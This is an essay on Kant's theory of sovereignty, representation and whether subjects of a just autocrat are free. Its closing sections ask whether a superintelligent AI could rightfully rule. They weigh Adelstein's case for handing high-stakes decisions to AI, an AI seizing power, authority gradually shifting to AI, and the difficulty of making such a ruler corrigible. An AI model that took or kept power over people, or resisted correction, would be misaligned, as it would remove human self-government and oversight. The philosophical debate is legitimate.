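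Welsch (2022), in *Kant on the Future of Representative Democracy*, bases a more radical reading on a parenthesis in the same sentence, where Kant lists the heads of state he has in mind: a king, the nobility, or the whole population, "the democratic union". Readers usually apply the sentence to a king who summons an assembly and thereby loses his power to it. But Welsch argues that, since the list includes the people, sovereignty must also return to them when they try to hand it to a parliament. He infers that a people cannot delegate its sovereignty to anyone.

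Welsch connects this with Kant's view that nobody can give up all his freedom by contract, because he would cease to be a person and the contract would be void. A people that authorised a king to decide everything for it would be attempting such a contract. The king therefore only appears to rule, and the people's common will rules even if they are unaware of it. Representative democracies are in the same position as long as citizens regularly hand over final decisions on public matters. Welsch does not want to abolish parliaments, but he thinks they must change until the people represent themselves through these bodies.

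The parenthesis counts against the view that Kant was thinking only of Louis XVI. The rest of Welsch's interpretation is hard to test, because he holds that Kant deliberately misled his readers and left apparent mistakes in the text as clues. One could dismiss any passage that contradicts this reading as deliberate deception. His conclusion also gives little basis for objecting to autocrats, because if the people always rule, a king who makes every law alone has not taken anything from them.

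Caranti rejects Welsch's approach. He takes 6:341 to mean only that those who hold power must use it in the people's name to protect the people's rights, with or without deputies. But Kant says in the same sentence that the citizens act through their deputies, and Caranti gives no good reason to treat the deputies as optional.

Alternatively, Kant's theory may be inconsistent. Demiray (2021), in *The Incongruity Between Kant’s Republicanism and His Conception of Sovereignty*, argues that Kant cannot combine his republicanism with his belief that supreme power must belong to a definite person or body. Kant says that an autocrat *is* the sovereign and does not merely represent him. Demiray takes this to mean that the autocrat does not hold his power in trust, since the people could demand something of a trustee. Yet Kant also says that whoever has the supreme power to legislate can control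 the people only through their collective will, and cannot control that will itself. The conflict is sharper over citizenship, because a republic's subjects are also its citizens and an autocrat's are not. Demiray therefore thinks an autocracy cannot have a republican government.

Kant could answer that an autocrat who governs in a republican manner still lacks a republican constitution, and that only such a constitution makes his subjects citizens. This answer removes the contradiction, but it implies that even the best autocrat leaves his people without something that right requires.

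Demiray would give up the idea of a personal sovereign. Autocracy, aristocracy and democracy would then be three forms of despotism, while in a republic supreme authority would belong to the law and no single office would have final authority over everything. Kant believed that disputes about rights would never end without a final authority. Demiray replies that different bodies can have final authority over different matters, as in federal states. The proposal makes Kant's republicanism more consistent, but it rules out his concession that an autocrat can rule in a republican manner, because every autocrat would be a despot by definition.

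Demiray also objects to a passage at 6:340, where Kant says that a sovereign may not change the form of state simply because he chooses to. Even a change to democracy could wrong the people, since they might abhor it and prefer another form. Demiray thinks this makes the existing sovereign irreplaceable. As far as Herb and Ludwig can see, this is the only passage where Kant makes a people's actual preference a standard of right, and he does not say how anyone should find out what that preference is. An autocrat may therefore imagine his people's consent to a tax, but he needs to know what they actually want before he changes the form of state. It is odd that Kant treats ordinary laws and the constitution so differently.

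### Monarchy and democracy in 1795 and 1797

Kant may have become less willing to let one person legislate between 1795 and 1797. In 1795 he thought a monarchy could reach a republican constitution more easily than any other form of state, and that a democracy could reach one only through violent revolution. In 1797 he called autocracy the most dangerous form of state for the people, and he no longer said that democracy was necessarily despotic.

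Byrd and Hruschka deny that the two verdicts conflict, and Caranti reports that Ludwig took the same position in a 1999 commentary. They think Kant was comparing executives in 1795 and ways of holding the whole power of the state in 1797. If so, he could prefer a single executive without recommending a single lawgiver. But this explanation depends on the executive-only reading, so it has the same difficulty with Frederick II.

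Five years before that commentary, Herb and Ludwig had found Kant's 1795 essay too obscure to show which power he meant. They explained the later change in his view by his distinction between the idea of a state and actual states. In 1797 Kant defined despotism as a corruption of that idea. An actual state of any form could come closer to despotism or to a republic, so he had no reason to call one of the three forms despotic in itself. He also now regarded every actual state as representative, because some head must always stand over the people. He therefore no longer included direct democracy among the forms of state, and his objection to it disappeared.

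Herb and Ludwig point out that Kant discussed representative democracy in his preparatory notes but left it out of the printed essay. They mention Claudia Langer's conjecture that he condemned democracy so sweepingly to make the essay more acceptable in turbulent times. If she is right, this condemnation is a poor guide to what Kant thought of democracy in 1795, but the evidence for her conjecture is only circumstantial.

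Hanisch, in *Kant on Democracy* (2016), also noticed that Kant had dropped the charge against democracy. According to Caranti, Hanisch, like Byrd and Hruschka, tends to infer from this that Kant had given up all his reasons for distrusting democracy. Caranti considers this a mistake and thinks Kant was making one argument in two steps, first about what each form of state permits and then about how likely each is to become despotic.

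This works well for monarchy, because one man's decision is enough to start a reform or undo it. Monarchy can therefore be both the quickest way to a republic and the greatest danger to the people. It works less well for democracy. Kant said in 1795 that a democracy could not reform itself peacefully, and he never explained how this fits with his later writing. He may have thought no explanation was needed, since he had condemned democracy only "in the strict sense of the word".

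Shell (2025), in *Representation and Democracy in the Metaphysics of Morals*, thinks there was a deeper change. Like many other scholars, she believes Kant came to prefer the people's actual consent over the hypothetical consent he had accepted in the mid-1780s. On her account, around 1784 he was relying on some future ruler who would know the world, understand what kind of constitution was possible and, most importantly, be willing to adopt it. Later events and the completion of his critical philosophy in 1790 gave him grounds to expect progress that did not ultimately depend on rulers' good will, and led him to ask more of citizens. Shell reads the *Metaphysics of Morals* as both a work of theory and a practical intervention in its own time, and finds in it an argument for a peculiar, "organic" kind of representative democracy.

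This would explain why Kant was more worried about autocracy in 1797, since an autocrat's subjects depend entirely on his good will. But Kant's view cannot have changed all at once. His clearest statement that possible consent is enough came in 1793 and his highest praise of monarchy in 1795, both after Shell thinks he had new grounds for confidence.

### Who counts as the people

Kant's idea of the people's legislature creates a further difficulty, because most of the people would have no vote in it. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:314–315), he distinguishes active citizens, who may vote, from passive citizens, who may not because they depend on others for their living. As in 1793, this excludes women and many working men. Taylor suspects Kant feared that dependants would vote as their employers, husbands or fathers told them to, which would in effect give those men several votes. Taylor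 notes that a secret ballot could have reduced this influence. Kant requires that anyone be able to work his way up from passive to active citizenship, but he never extends this to women. Taylor finds no reason in Kant's philosophy to deny the vote to, for example, a rich widow who depends on nobody.

Schlegel had already rejected such exclusions in 1796. He thought one may deny people the vote only if one can prove that they have no free will, as with children and the insane, or that their will contradicts the general will, as with criminals. He did not think it was enough to presume that the poor are corruptible or that women are weak.

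These exclusions weaken Kant's case against autocrats, which was that they decide for others. When the deputies of property-owning men make a law for servants and women, some people are again deciding for others. Kant can reply that the deputies may pass only laws that everyone, including those who cannot vote, could agree to. But an autocrat can say the same about his laws. Kant then has to explain why possible consent is enough for a maid who will never vote but not for her master. The view that only the people can make law is therefore much more convincing with Schlegel's electorate than with Kant's.

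### The duty of autocrats in 1798

Kant's statement in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (7:90–91) is a good test of all these readings, because he published it a year after the *Metaphysics of Morals*. It includes both the provisional duty of autocratic monarchs to rule in a republican manner and the principle that those who obey the law should also make it. Kant evidently did not think that the people's right to make law cancelled the monarchs' duty.

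The executive-only reading fits this passage badly. A king who only carried out laws passed by the people's deputies would not have to imagine what a mature people would prescribe to itself, because the deputies would already have decided. Taylor can still read the passage as describing an absolute king who is preparing the way for a republic, but this king makes the laws himself. Shell's account is consistent with the passage if Kant merely preferred actual consent, but not if he had come to require it, since he allows the monarch to do without it here.

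Herb and Ludwig have the easiest explanation. They take the people's right to make law as the standard for every state, which only a representative democracy truly meets, and they read the duty of monarchs as what this standard requires until such a democracy exists. They discuss a preparatory note for *Toward Perpetual Peace* that supports this reading, in which Kant says that kings and nobles can govern in a republican way if they have deliberately adopted principles for gradually limiting their own power through the voice of the people. According to that note, at least, a king who intends to make all the laws himself for ever does not govern in a republican manner, however good his laws are.

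On this reading, an autocrat exercises an authority that belongs to the people and has no right to keep it permanently. This seems to conflict with Kant's remark that the autocrat is himself the sovereign. But Kant may have meant only that no other actual person stands above an autocrat, since a page earlier (6:338) he describes the head of an actual state as a physical person who represents the supreme power and makes the idea of it effective.

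If Kant had meant at 6:313 that only laws the people had actually made were valid, nobody in Prussia would have had to obey the king's laws. He drew no such conclusion and insisted in the same book that subjects must obey even an unjust ruler.

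## Whether subjects of a just autocrat are free

The subjects of an unjust autocrat have plenty to complain about, even though Kant forbids them to resist. It is less obvious what the subjects of a just autocrat lack. Suppose a miller lives for forty years under a king whose laws all pass the test of possible consent. The king leaves ministers and courts to apply the laws, lets critics publish, and exempts none of his friends from taxes. But he could have made a different law at any time, and nobody would have had the right to stop him.

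The miller may object that he depended on luck, since his king could have made bad mistakes, become corrupt, or died young and left the throne to a cruel son. This objection concerns risk, and it would lose its force if somebody could guarantee how the king and his heirs would behave. The miller may also object that he spent his life obeying laws he had no part in making. This objection concerns his status, and he could raise it even if the king were certain never to do wrong. Kant gives grounds for both objections, and a defender of autocracy who answers one has usually not answered the other.

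### The right to be one's own master

Kant thinks that every human being is born with exactly one right, freedom. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he defines it as "independence of the compulsory will of another", insofar as it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law (6:237). This right includes equality, because nobody may bind me to more than I could bind him to in return. It also makes each person by right his own master, or *sui juris*, the Roman term for someone not under another's authority.

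Kant means independence from other people's choices, not from law. A law against diverting streams restricts the miller, but it restricts the landowner upstream in the same way and protects the mill. Without it, the miller would have water only as long as the landowner let it flow, and he would depend on the landowner's choice even in years when the stream was full. Demiray therefore describes Kant's independence as a status that people hold against one another. Just laws do not diminish it, but a person at someone else's mercy lacks it, however benevolent the other may be.

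The king's laws are hard to place on either side of this line. They are general rules that bind everyone, like the law about streams, but they exist only because one man chose them. Kant's definitions of freedom under law conflict on whether the miller is free. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant defines it as the right to obey only those external laws to which one *could* have consented, which makes the miller free. Two years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:314), he describes it as obeying only laws to which one *has* consented, a condition the miller does not meet.

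Kant may have been defining a different thing each time. At 6:314 he lists the attributes of a citizen, and an autocrat's subjects are not citizens. On the next page, he says that passive citizens, who have no vote, keep their freedom and equality as human beings. On this reading, the miller is like a servant in Kant's republic. He is free as a human being and equal to the other subjects, but he lacks the independence of a citizen who helps to make the law. The comparison is not exact, because Kant requires that a servant be able to work his way up to a vote, and no one can gain a vote under an autocrat.

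On Kant's terms, the best case for the autocrat is probably that he can give his subjects everything except citizenship. This leaves open whether they can rely on what he gives them, and whether citizenship matters for anything besides making good laws more likely.

### What the well-fed sheep lack

In the passage about docile sheep in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (7:86–87), Kant comes close to answering the second question. He thinks even contented subjects would be roused if their ruler announced that they had no rights against him and owed their happiness only to his beneficence.

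The announcement would take nothing away from them, and they could still expect their usual dinner that evening. It would give them new information about risk, since a ruler who thinks his people have no rights is more likely to mistreat them, but this is not Kant's explanation. For him, everything depends on the principle on which a government provides for its subjects.

Kant could mean, as in his attack on paternal government, that the government should provide for people because they have a right to it, not because the ruler is kind. Suppose two kings give the same bread to the poor in a famine, one out of pity and the other because he thinks the state owes it to them. The second king treats the hungry as people with rights. The miller's king is like him, since he asks of every law whether his subjects could agree to it.

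In the rest of the note, however, Kant argues that welfare cannot supply a principle at all, because people look for it in different things. Someone who is conscious of his freedom can therefore demand only a government in which the people also legislate. The miller's king does not provide this. Kant adds that this right is only an idea, which a people may not pursue by revolution. He ends the note by saying that a people will be satisfied with its constitution if its ruler, though an autocrat, governs in a republican way.

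Kant says only that such a people will be satisfied, not that it has all it may demand, so the ending is less of a retreat than it looks. The sheep were also satisfied until their master explained his principles. An autocrat who governs in a republican manner could explain his own honestly and cause less trouble, because he would tell his subjects that they do have rights. They would still be entitled to want a share in legislation. The miller's forty contented years are therefore good evidence that his king governed well, but not that the miller had everything he was due.

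### Good emperors and their heirs

Kant's remarks on the emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius concern risk. Kant observes that both had enough power to keep their dreadful heirs, Domitian and Commodus, from the throne. Neither did so, although defenders of monarchy recommend such unlimited power as a means of doing good.

Kant was arguing against defenders of absolute monarchy who, as Brecher and Weber explain in *Tugend, Wissen und Macht bei Kant und Platon* (2025), liked to quote Pope's line about the best administered government. The Swiss journalist Jacques Mallet du Pan quoted it at the end of a book on the French Revolution, and the philosopher Johann August Eberhard ended a work on constitutions with it. Eberhard thought it a mistake to blame a state's faults on its constitution, since any form of government is good if rulers administer it wisely. In 1797, Kant called this a consolation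 meant to keep the people content with autocracy, and replied that the best constitution is the one that makes whoever administers the state into the best ruler (6:339). Brecher and Weber see a change from 1784, when Kant still entertained the ideal of an enlightened ruler.

Eberhard could answer that an autocrat can also choose his successor carefully. Rome provides some support for this. The four emperors before Marcus Aurelius each adopted a capable man as his heir, and the empire had good rulers for more than eighty years. But none of them had a surviving son. Marcus did, and he left the empire to that son, Commodus, who ruled badly. The practice lasted only until an emperor had a personal reason to abandon it, and no law required him to continue it.

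This shows that good rule by an autocrat is precarious, but it doesn't settle whether the Romans were free while Marcus was alive. If people are free as long as nobody wrongs them, the Romans lost their freedom when Commodus began to abuse his power. Kant instead traces the trouble to the constitution, which was as bad under Marcus as under his son, although fewer people had reason to notice.

### How power affects a king's judgement

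An autocrat's subjects also run a risk while the good king is still on the throne. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:369), Kant responds to Plato's proposal that philosophers should be kings. He says we should neither expect nor wish for this, because "holding power inevitably corrupts the free judgments of reason". He gives the example of the jurist, whose symbols are the scales of right and the sword of justice. When one side of the scales will not sink, the jurist is tempted to throw in the sword, winning by force without a better argument.

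Brecher and Weber contrast this with Plato's view. Plato thinks people act badly because they do not know what is good, so he can hope to produce just rulers through an education that lasts until they are fifty. Kant thinks everybody already knows in principle what duty requires. People do wrong because they want to be exceptions to rules that they want others to keep, and they reinterpret the rules to suit themselves. More education would not remove this tendency, and power makes it easier to act on. Niesen, they report, instead locates the danger in situations where nobody can contradict the speaker, and an absolute king spends most of his life in such situations.

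On either account, the danger directly affects the test of possible consent, because only the king applies it with authority, and he can misapply it in good faith. Suppose he exempts the royal forests from a land tax and sincerely believes that a whole people could agree to this, because the forests supply timber for the navy. He might be right, but he is badly placed to judge the matter impartially, since he reached his conclusion partly because he wanted it.

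Kant's remedy is to let philosophers speak publicly. He thinks they can judge freely because they have no power, and Brecher and Weber infer that he would not have made them court advisers, since closeness to the ruler would corrupt their judgment too. He asks the state only to let philosophers speak and to listen to them. It need not consult them officially or prefer their principles to the jurists' opinions. He gives the same advice to peoples who rule themselves under laws of equality, so he evidently thought power could corrupt judgment in a republic too.

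### Who is to master the master

Kant had already generalised the problem in the sixth proposition of *Idea for a Universal History* (8:23). Human beings, he argues, want a law that limits everyone's freedom, but selfish impulses tempt them to exempt themselves from it wherever they can. Each person therefore needs a master who can make him obey laws that hold for everyone. This master can only come from the human race, so he needs a master too. Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from the crooked wood that human beings are made of.

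Kant even writes that anyone who has no one above him will *always* abuse his freedom. If he meant this literally, there could be no just autocrat, and asking whether such a ruler's subjects are free would be pointless. But he later told monarchs that they have a duty to govern in a republican manner, and he did not believe anyone can have a duty to do the impossible. It makes more sense to read the sixth proposition as a claim about what people may rely on. On this reading, a just autocrat is possible, but it is unsound to depend on finding one, and then another to succeed him.

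The argument is not obviously a reason to prefer a republic, because Kant says that the difficulty is the same whether the master is a single person or a group chosen for the purpose. An assembly that is the highest authority can exempt its members from the taxes it imposes, and nobody above it can make them pay. In 1784 Kant thought that even an approximate solution needed a correct idea of the constitution, long experience of the world, and a good will ready to accept that constitution. He expected the three to come together very late, if at all.

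### Freedom as non-domination

A king who was certain to remain just would pose none of these dangers, but the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that his subjects would still be unfree. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit draws on the Roman idea of a free person, who could make a standard range of choices with the law's protection, whatever others wanted him to do. The slave had no such security, and was completely unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Pettit develops this into the ideal of freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone who could interfere at his own discretion. He prefers to speak of "independency" on another's will, because "independence" might suggest that a free person has to be self-sufficient. In Prospect's interview *Just freedom: Philip Pettit and the republican idea of liberty*, he says that you are not free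 if you live under another person's power, even if that person is really nice to you.

The historian Quentin Skinner found the same idea among English opponents of the crown in the seventeenth century, and Demiray uses his account to interpret Kant. These opponents held that people who live under a ruler with discretionary powers outside the law already live as slaves, even if he never uses those powers or uses them only with great care for their liberties. They may have every civil right, but only for as long as he allows it.

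Pettit objects to a master's power even when there is no risk that he will abuse it, although many masters do. A slave whose master is certain to remain kind still acts with his master's permission. The miller is in a similar position. He can build a second mill because the law permits it, and the law permits it because the king has not chosen otherwise.

In *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, Pettit says that the freedom as independence that Kant prioritizes is in effect freedom as non-domination. Both Kant and Pettit oppose freedom to having a master and think that good law makes people free instead of merely restricting them. But they are not asking quite the same question. Pettit is concerned with the power others have over me, and critics have objected that on this view nobody could ever be free, since enough of my neighbours acting together could always overpower me.

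Kant can avoid this difficulty because he is concerned with what others have a right to do. If the miller's neighbours join forces to stop his second mill, they commit a crime, and the courts should help him. If the king forbids it by law, the miller has to obey, and the courts will enforce the ban. The neighbours may well be stronger than the king's nearest constable, but only the king has the authority to decide what the miller may do.

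Niko Kolodny has challenged the role republicans give non-domination in explaining what a state owes its citizens. He objects to masters because they place other people beneath them, and Pettit reports that on this view, too, a person ought to have "no other individual as master". A follower of Kolodny might say that the miller is the king's inferior, and that we need not call him unfree as well. Kant would hardly have separated these two complaints, because he makes equality part of the innate right to freedom, and the miller can never bind the king by laws as the king can bind him.

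### A sovereign whom nobody can coerce

If the miller objects to being subject to a power nobody can control, moving to a republic may not help him. Kant says that the head of a state has only rights against his subjects and no duties that anyone could compel him to perform (6:319). An elected parliament that holds the supreme power is as much beyond coercion as a king. Kant also calls it absurd to have a "moderate" constitution, which would let the people's representatives resist the ruler (6:320).

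Kant and modern republicans differ sharply on this point. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit defends the mixed constitution, which divides power among several bodies so that none is supreme. The Greek historian Polybius popularized this ideal in the second century BCE. Pettit also replies to the objection, which Kant would have raised, that dividing power undermines the centre of sovereignty a legal system needs.

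An example from Kant suggests that the law cannot fully control the sovereign, even in a republic. If it could, legislators would make only general rules, officials would have only the powers those rules gave them, and nobody would have arbitrary power over anyone, even if the people themselves could not control the sovereign. In Kant's example, almost the entire population has taken part in a murder. The law requires death for every murderer, so a conscientious court would have to execute the people and thereby destroy the state. Kant says that in such an emergency the sovereign must be able to take over the judge's role and impose a lesser sentence, such as deportation. It must do this by a decree based on its own power (*Machtspruch*), because it cannot do so under public law.

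The example is bizarre, but Kant reasons similarly about more ordinary dangers. When the state is close to dissolution, he allows the sovereign to depart from existing law by raising forced loans. In each case the sovereign sets aside the usual rules to save the legal order they depend on. No law can list all such emergencies in advance, and only the sovereign can decide with authority whether one has arisen. Law therefore cannot fully bind the sovereign's judgement, whether the sovereign is a king or an assembly.

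In both a republic and an autocracy, somebody has a final discretion that no court can review. This is a problem for the view that laws rule in a republic and a man rules in an autocracy. If any such discretion makes people unfree, nobody in a Kantian state is free, and the miller has no special grievance against his king.

### How a republic changes the subject's position

The miller's position would still be different in a republic, because the people with power over him would not hold it in the way the king does. If the powers are separate, the legislature cannot order someone to close his mill. It has to make a rule for mills in general, which would affect its own supporters, or find an official who will misapply an existing rule. The official who comes to close the mill is himself subject to the law, and the legislature may remove the head of the executive who sent him.

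A just autocrat can also offer the miller much of this protection. If he leaves administration to his ministers and judgement to his courts, the miller can sue a dishonest official, and the king can dismiss a minister who abuses his office. The two regimes differ more clearly in who makes the law. The deputies in a republic have no superior when they act together, but each is individually subject to the law. A deputy who votes for a tax has to pay it, and if he diverts the miller's stream, the miller can take him to court.

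Elected deputies therefore satisfy a condition that an autocrat cannot. Kant says in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that under civil equality no one can legally bind another without submitting to a law by which the other could bind him in the same way. Every deputy submits to such a law, so each of the republic's masters has a master, in the terms of the sixth proposition. Nobody can coerce an autocrat, even in his private affairs. Electing deputies does not solve Kant's problem completely, since they may agree to favour themselves as a group. But they have to do so openly and by general laws, and voters can replace them.

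Whether a just autocrat's subjects are free depends largely on whether such arrangements only protect rights or are part of what it means to have them. If they only protect rights, the miller has no complaint as long as his king protects his rights equally well. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, stress that for Kant people can achieve rightful relations only by entering a legal condition with a defined constitutional form, which supports the second view. On that view, the division of power between the miller and his king can be defective even while the king behaves perfectly, just as a contract that one party may cancel at will is a poor contract even if he never cancels it.

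A republic still needs decent people to run it, since judges can take bribes and voters can elect scoundrels. Brecher and Weber argue that Kant's reliance on constitutions presupposes certain competences and virtues in those who govern. So people in a republic still depend on the good will of others, but the republic spreads this dependence over many people, most of whom depend on one another in return, while the miller depends on one man who does not depend on him.

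### A ruler who could do no wrong

If the miller's king could not err, be corrupted or die, the examples of Marcus Aurelius, the jurist's sword and the crooked wood would be irrelevant, and any remaining case against autocracy would not depend on risk. Kant considers a similar case in a note to his definition of freedom in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where he asks whether human rights hold even in relation to higher beings.

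Kant says that even divine laws bind me only insofar as I could have consented to them through my own reason. He then imagines the most exalted being in the world apart from God, "a great Aeon" (the Gnostic term for a spirit of the highest rank). If we each do our duty in our own positions, Kant sees no reason why I should have only the obligation to obey and the Aeon should have the right to command. God is the one exception to this equality, because the idea of duty does not apply to Him. Even a flawless king has duties, so he is in the Aeon's position, not God's.

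Kant accepts that every state needs a head whom the subjects must obey, but he denies that a being's superiority gives it the right to command. The flawless king can therefore claim authority only as a representative of the people's united will, not because he is wise. A representative who acts for people who cannot yet act for themselves has no claim to keep his authority once they can, even if he would still make better decisions than they would.

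If a republic replaced the flawless king, the miller would gain more than a tiny influence on the laws. The king's defenders can fairly object that one vote among a million would almost never decide anything and that the laws would probably get worse. People who care only about the content of the laws therefore have good reason to keep the king. But suppose the miller thinks the law on streams should be changed. Under the king, he can publish his reasons and send a petition, but if the king says no, the matter ends until the king reconsiders. In a republic, he can put the same reasons to people who have no more right than he has to settle the question, stand for election, and keep trying to persuade them after he has lost.

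## Whether the concession would cover a superintelligent ruler

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a ruler much like the flawless king, in the form of a superintelligent system that would far exceed human abilities in almost every field. A few would welcome government by such a system. If it held final political authority over a people, wished them well, and made only laws that they could have given themselves, Kant's concession to monarchs might seem to cover it.

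Nobody appears to have published this argument from Kant. Chung and Schiff's *AI and the Social Contract* tests the use of AI in government against five other social contract theorists, from Hobbes to Robert Nozick. Applying the concession to AI therefore means inferring from what Kant wrote about human rulers. Whether it applies depends largely on which of his objections to autocracy concern human weakness and which would hold against any ruler.

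### The case for a licence

Kant's argument that every master needs a master concerns human weakness. In a footnote (8:23), he says we do not know what the inhabitants of other planets are like. So he did not claim that every rational being would abuse power, and a machine without selfish impulses might be an exception.

Such a machine might also apply the test of possible consent more accurately than a king. It could work out how a tax would affect every household and notice an exemption that favoured a few estates, which a king who owned one of them might miss. It would have no family to enrich, and it would not grow old and leave the state to an heir like Commodus. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, notes that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he recommended.

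*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives similar reasons for trusting AI with government, namely that it may see more than people do, judge more consistently and have no stake in the outcome. But the paper also explains that what a system detects depends on its training data and on the objective its developers trained it to meet. The developers and operators would also control how its mistakes were corrected. A ruler without a family could therefore still favour the people who made it, even if nobody intended this.

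If its makers could avoid that fault, the case for a licence would be serious. Kant's examples of bad heirs, corrupted judgement and selfish exemptions would no longer count against such a ruler, and it might govern in a republican manner more reliably than Frederick II did.

### A recent defence of handing decisions to AI

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks AI could surpass people in virtue, because its developers can aim for good character, which evolution did not do. He also thinks it could be far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to manage very rapid technological change.

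His other main reason is that humans have often been wrong about morality. Past societies did terrible things without recognising them as wrong, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He doubts that AI advice would be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. He compares giving people a veto over a wiser system to letting a beginner veto a chess champion's moves.

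Bentham's Bulldog says that before any handover, people should have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. The systems should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that they revise only for good reasons, and have already succeeded at lesser tasks such as running a company. In a sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AI would probably come closer to those answers than humans even if it never found them.

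He also replies to the objection that handing power to AI would disenfranchise humanity. Voters already hand decisions to representatives, he argues, and voting may be valuable because of the quality of the decisions it produces. If conscious digital minds come to outnumber humans, keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than sharing it. As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use the resources beyond it.

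Like Kant, Adelstein does not think that people's approval makes a decision right. But he wants the ruler to pursue whatever is objectively best, whereas Kant's ruler asks which laws free and equal people could accept. One of Adelstein's proposals would not need Kant's concession. If digital minds received the vote and became the majority, the state would have more citizens and no autocrat. However, one system could run many copies of itself and so multiply its votes, much as Kant seems to have feared that masters would gain extra votes through their servants.

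### Whether anyone may install such a ruler

Kant told existing monarchs how they should use their power, but he did not give anyone permission to create a monarch. Similarly, a court may order someone who holds another person's property to look after it until the owner can take it back, but that order does not give anyone permission to take property.

Suppose an autocrat left his country to a superintelligent system because it would govern better than his son. He would be treating the state as his property. Kant forbids rulers to give states away, because a state is a society of human beings that nobody else may dispose of. Appointing a better autocrat would not fulfil the ruler's duty to prepare a legislature.

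A republic would have even less excuse than a monarchy for accepting such a ruler, since it already has the constitution that monarchs are supposed to work towards. Kant holds that a contract to give up all one's rights cancels itself. If so, citizens could not vote to hand over all their authority. They could let a system draft laws or manage a power grid, provided they could take the task back. But Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how limited grants of power might add up. A legislature sees the system do well in one field and gives it another, then a third. Each step is a lawful democratic decision, but the legislature ends up with little left to decide. Kant offers no rule for when such a series of grants amounts to giving up all authority. One sign would be that the legislature could no longer do the work itself.

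A system might also take power without permission. Kant's position on this case is awkward for opponents of AI rule, because he says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:322–323) that once a revolution has succeeded, subjects must obey the new government even though nobody had a right to begin it. If this held for machines, people would have to obey a ruler that nobody was entitled to install. The concession would require the system, once in power, to govern in a republican manner. Kant's theory therefore gives people good reason not to create such a ruler, but it offers little help if one already governs them.

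### Happiness and principles

A superintelligent ruler might know better than people themselves what would make them happy. This would weaken Kant's objection that no single law can aim at happiness for everyone, because a ruler that understood everyone individually would not need a single law. It could arrange for each person to be happy in his own way.

But the superintelligent ruler would then govern by making millions of separate decisions. A lawmaker that decides every case itself is a despot by Kant's definition, however well each decision suits the person it affects.

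Kant's complaint that the subjects of a paternal ruler can only wait for his judgement would still apply if the ruler's predictions were accurate. Suppose the system correctly predicts that the miller will lose his savings if he builds a second mill, and forbids him to build. Kant thinks people may seek happiness as they see fit provided they wrong nobody, and the miller would wrong nobody by building. A general law that let the ruler stop all ruinous investments would have the same fault. The system could instead publish its forecast, which would help the miller decide.

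Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* similarly distinguishes the ability to detect errors from the right to decide which ones to correct. A system that knew exactly what everybody needed would still be only an excellent adviser.

Adelstein could reply that his AI would pursue moral truth, which includes more than happiness. But Kant warns legislators in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (6:96) against using coercion to create a community devoted to ethical ends. The law can stop people from wronging one another, but it cannot make them virtuous. Even a system that had solved every problem in ethics would therefore have no right to enforce all its solutions.

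A superintelligent ruler could enforce moral duties that concern people's rights, and better moral knowledge would help it do so. If some digital minds turned out to be persons, a law that let humans own them would be unjust, because the digital minds could not agree to it. A ruler that recognised them as persons before anyone else did would apply the test of possible consent better, since it would know whose agreement mattered.

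### Ruling for a time and ruling for ever

Kant's monarch governs in a republican manner provisionally, until the people can make their own laws. Two superintelligent systems could pass exactly the same good laws even if one was designed to rule permanently and the other to prepare the people for self-government and then hand lawmaking back to them. The concession could cover only the second, at least if Kant meant the duty to govern this way to be temporary.

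The permanent system would bind future generations to an arrangement they could not correct, and Kant objected to an unalterable creed for the same reason. Its lack of a successor also looks less attractive here, because a machine that never wears out would deprive the state of the chance to change course that a human autocrat's death provides.

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, does not want to fix the future in this way. He wants AI that keeps revising its values and, if the handover comes early, a legal procedure by which humans could take power back. In an interview, Forethought also raised the alternative of an irreversible handover. An option for humans to take power back is valuable, but weaker than a commitment by the AI to return it. Adelstein expects AI to make nearly every important decision eventually. His main reason is that it will decide better than people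 do, and that reason would grow stronger as the systems improved. Kant allows delay because a people is unprepared or its neighbours are dangerous, and both conditions can pass. Of Adelstein's reasons, only the need for speed might be temporary.

Rost describes how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, with full authority to preserve the constitution but not to alter it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the office worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, who could punish him for staying on. A superintelligent ruler would have no such reason to leave. Its makers would have to give it what AI researchers call corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and shutdown even when it could resist. No one has shown how to guarantee this in a system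 that capable, though Rost allows that a system might come to value corrigibility through its own reasoning.

A fixed date for the return of power would be easier to check than the system's opinion of whether the people were ready. But the people might be less ready on that date than at the start. In his essay on enlightenment, Kant describes how comfortable it is to have a book that thinks for you, a pastor who acts as your conscience and a doctor who chooses your diet. A superintelligent ruler could do all three. To prepare people for lawmaking, it would have to let them make some real decisions early on, and accept decisions worse than its own.

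### Whether an AI can act in the people's name

Kant's monarch makes laws in the name of the people's united will. Not being a citizen would not by itself prevent an AI from representing citizens in this way. The elector of Hanover, a foreigner, became king of Great Britain in 1714, and none of Kant's objections to autocracy depends on where the ruler was born. A lawyer can likewise represent a family without joining it.

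The concession states a duty, and it is less clear that an AI can have duties. Kant defines a person as a subject to whom actions can be imputed (6:223), meaning one who is responsible for them. If a superintelligent system is not a person in this sense, it cannot owe anyone republican government. It would be a tool, and the real rulers would be the people who designed or controlled it. They would have private interests and mortal successors, so the case for a licence would fail.

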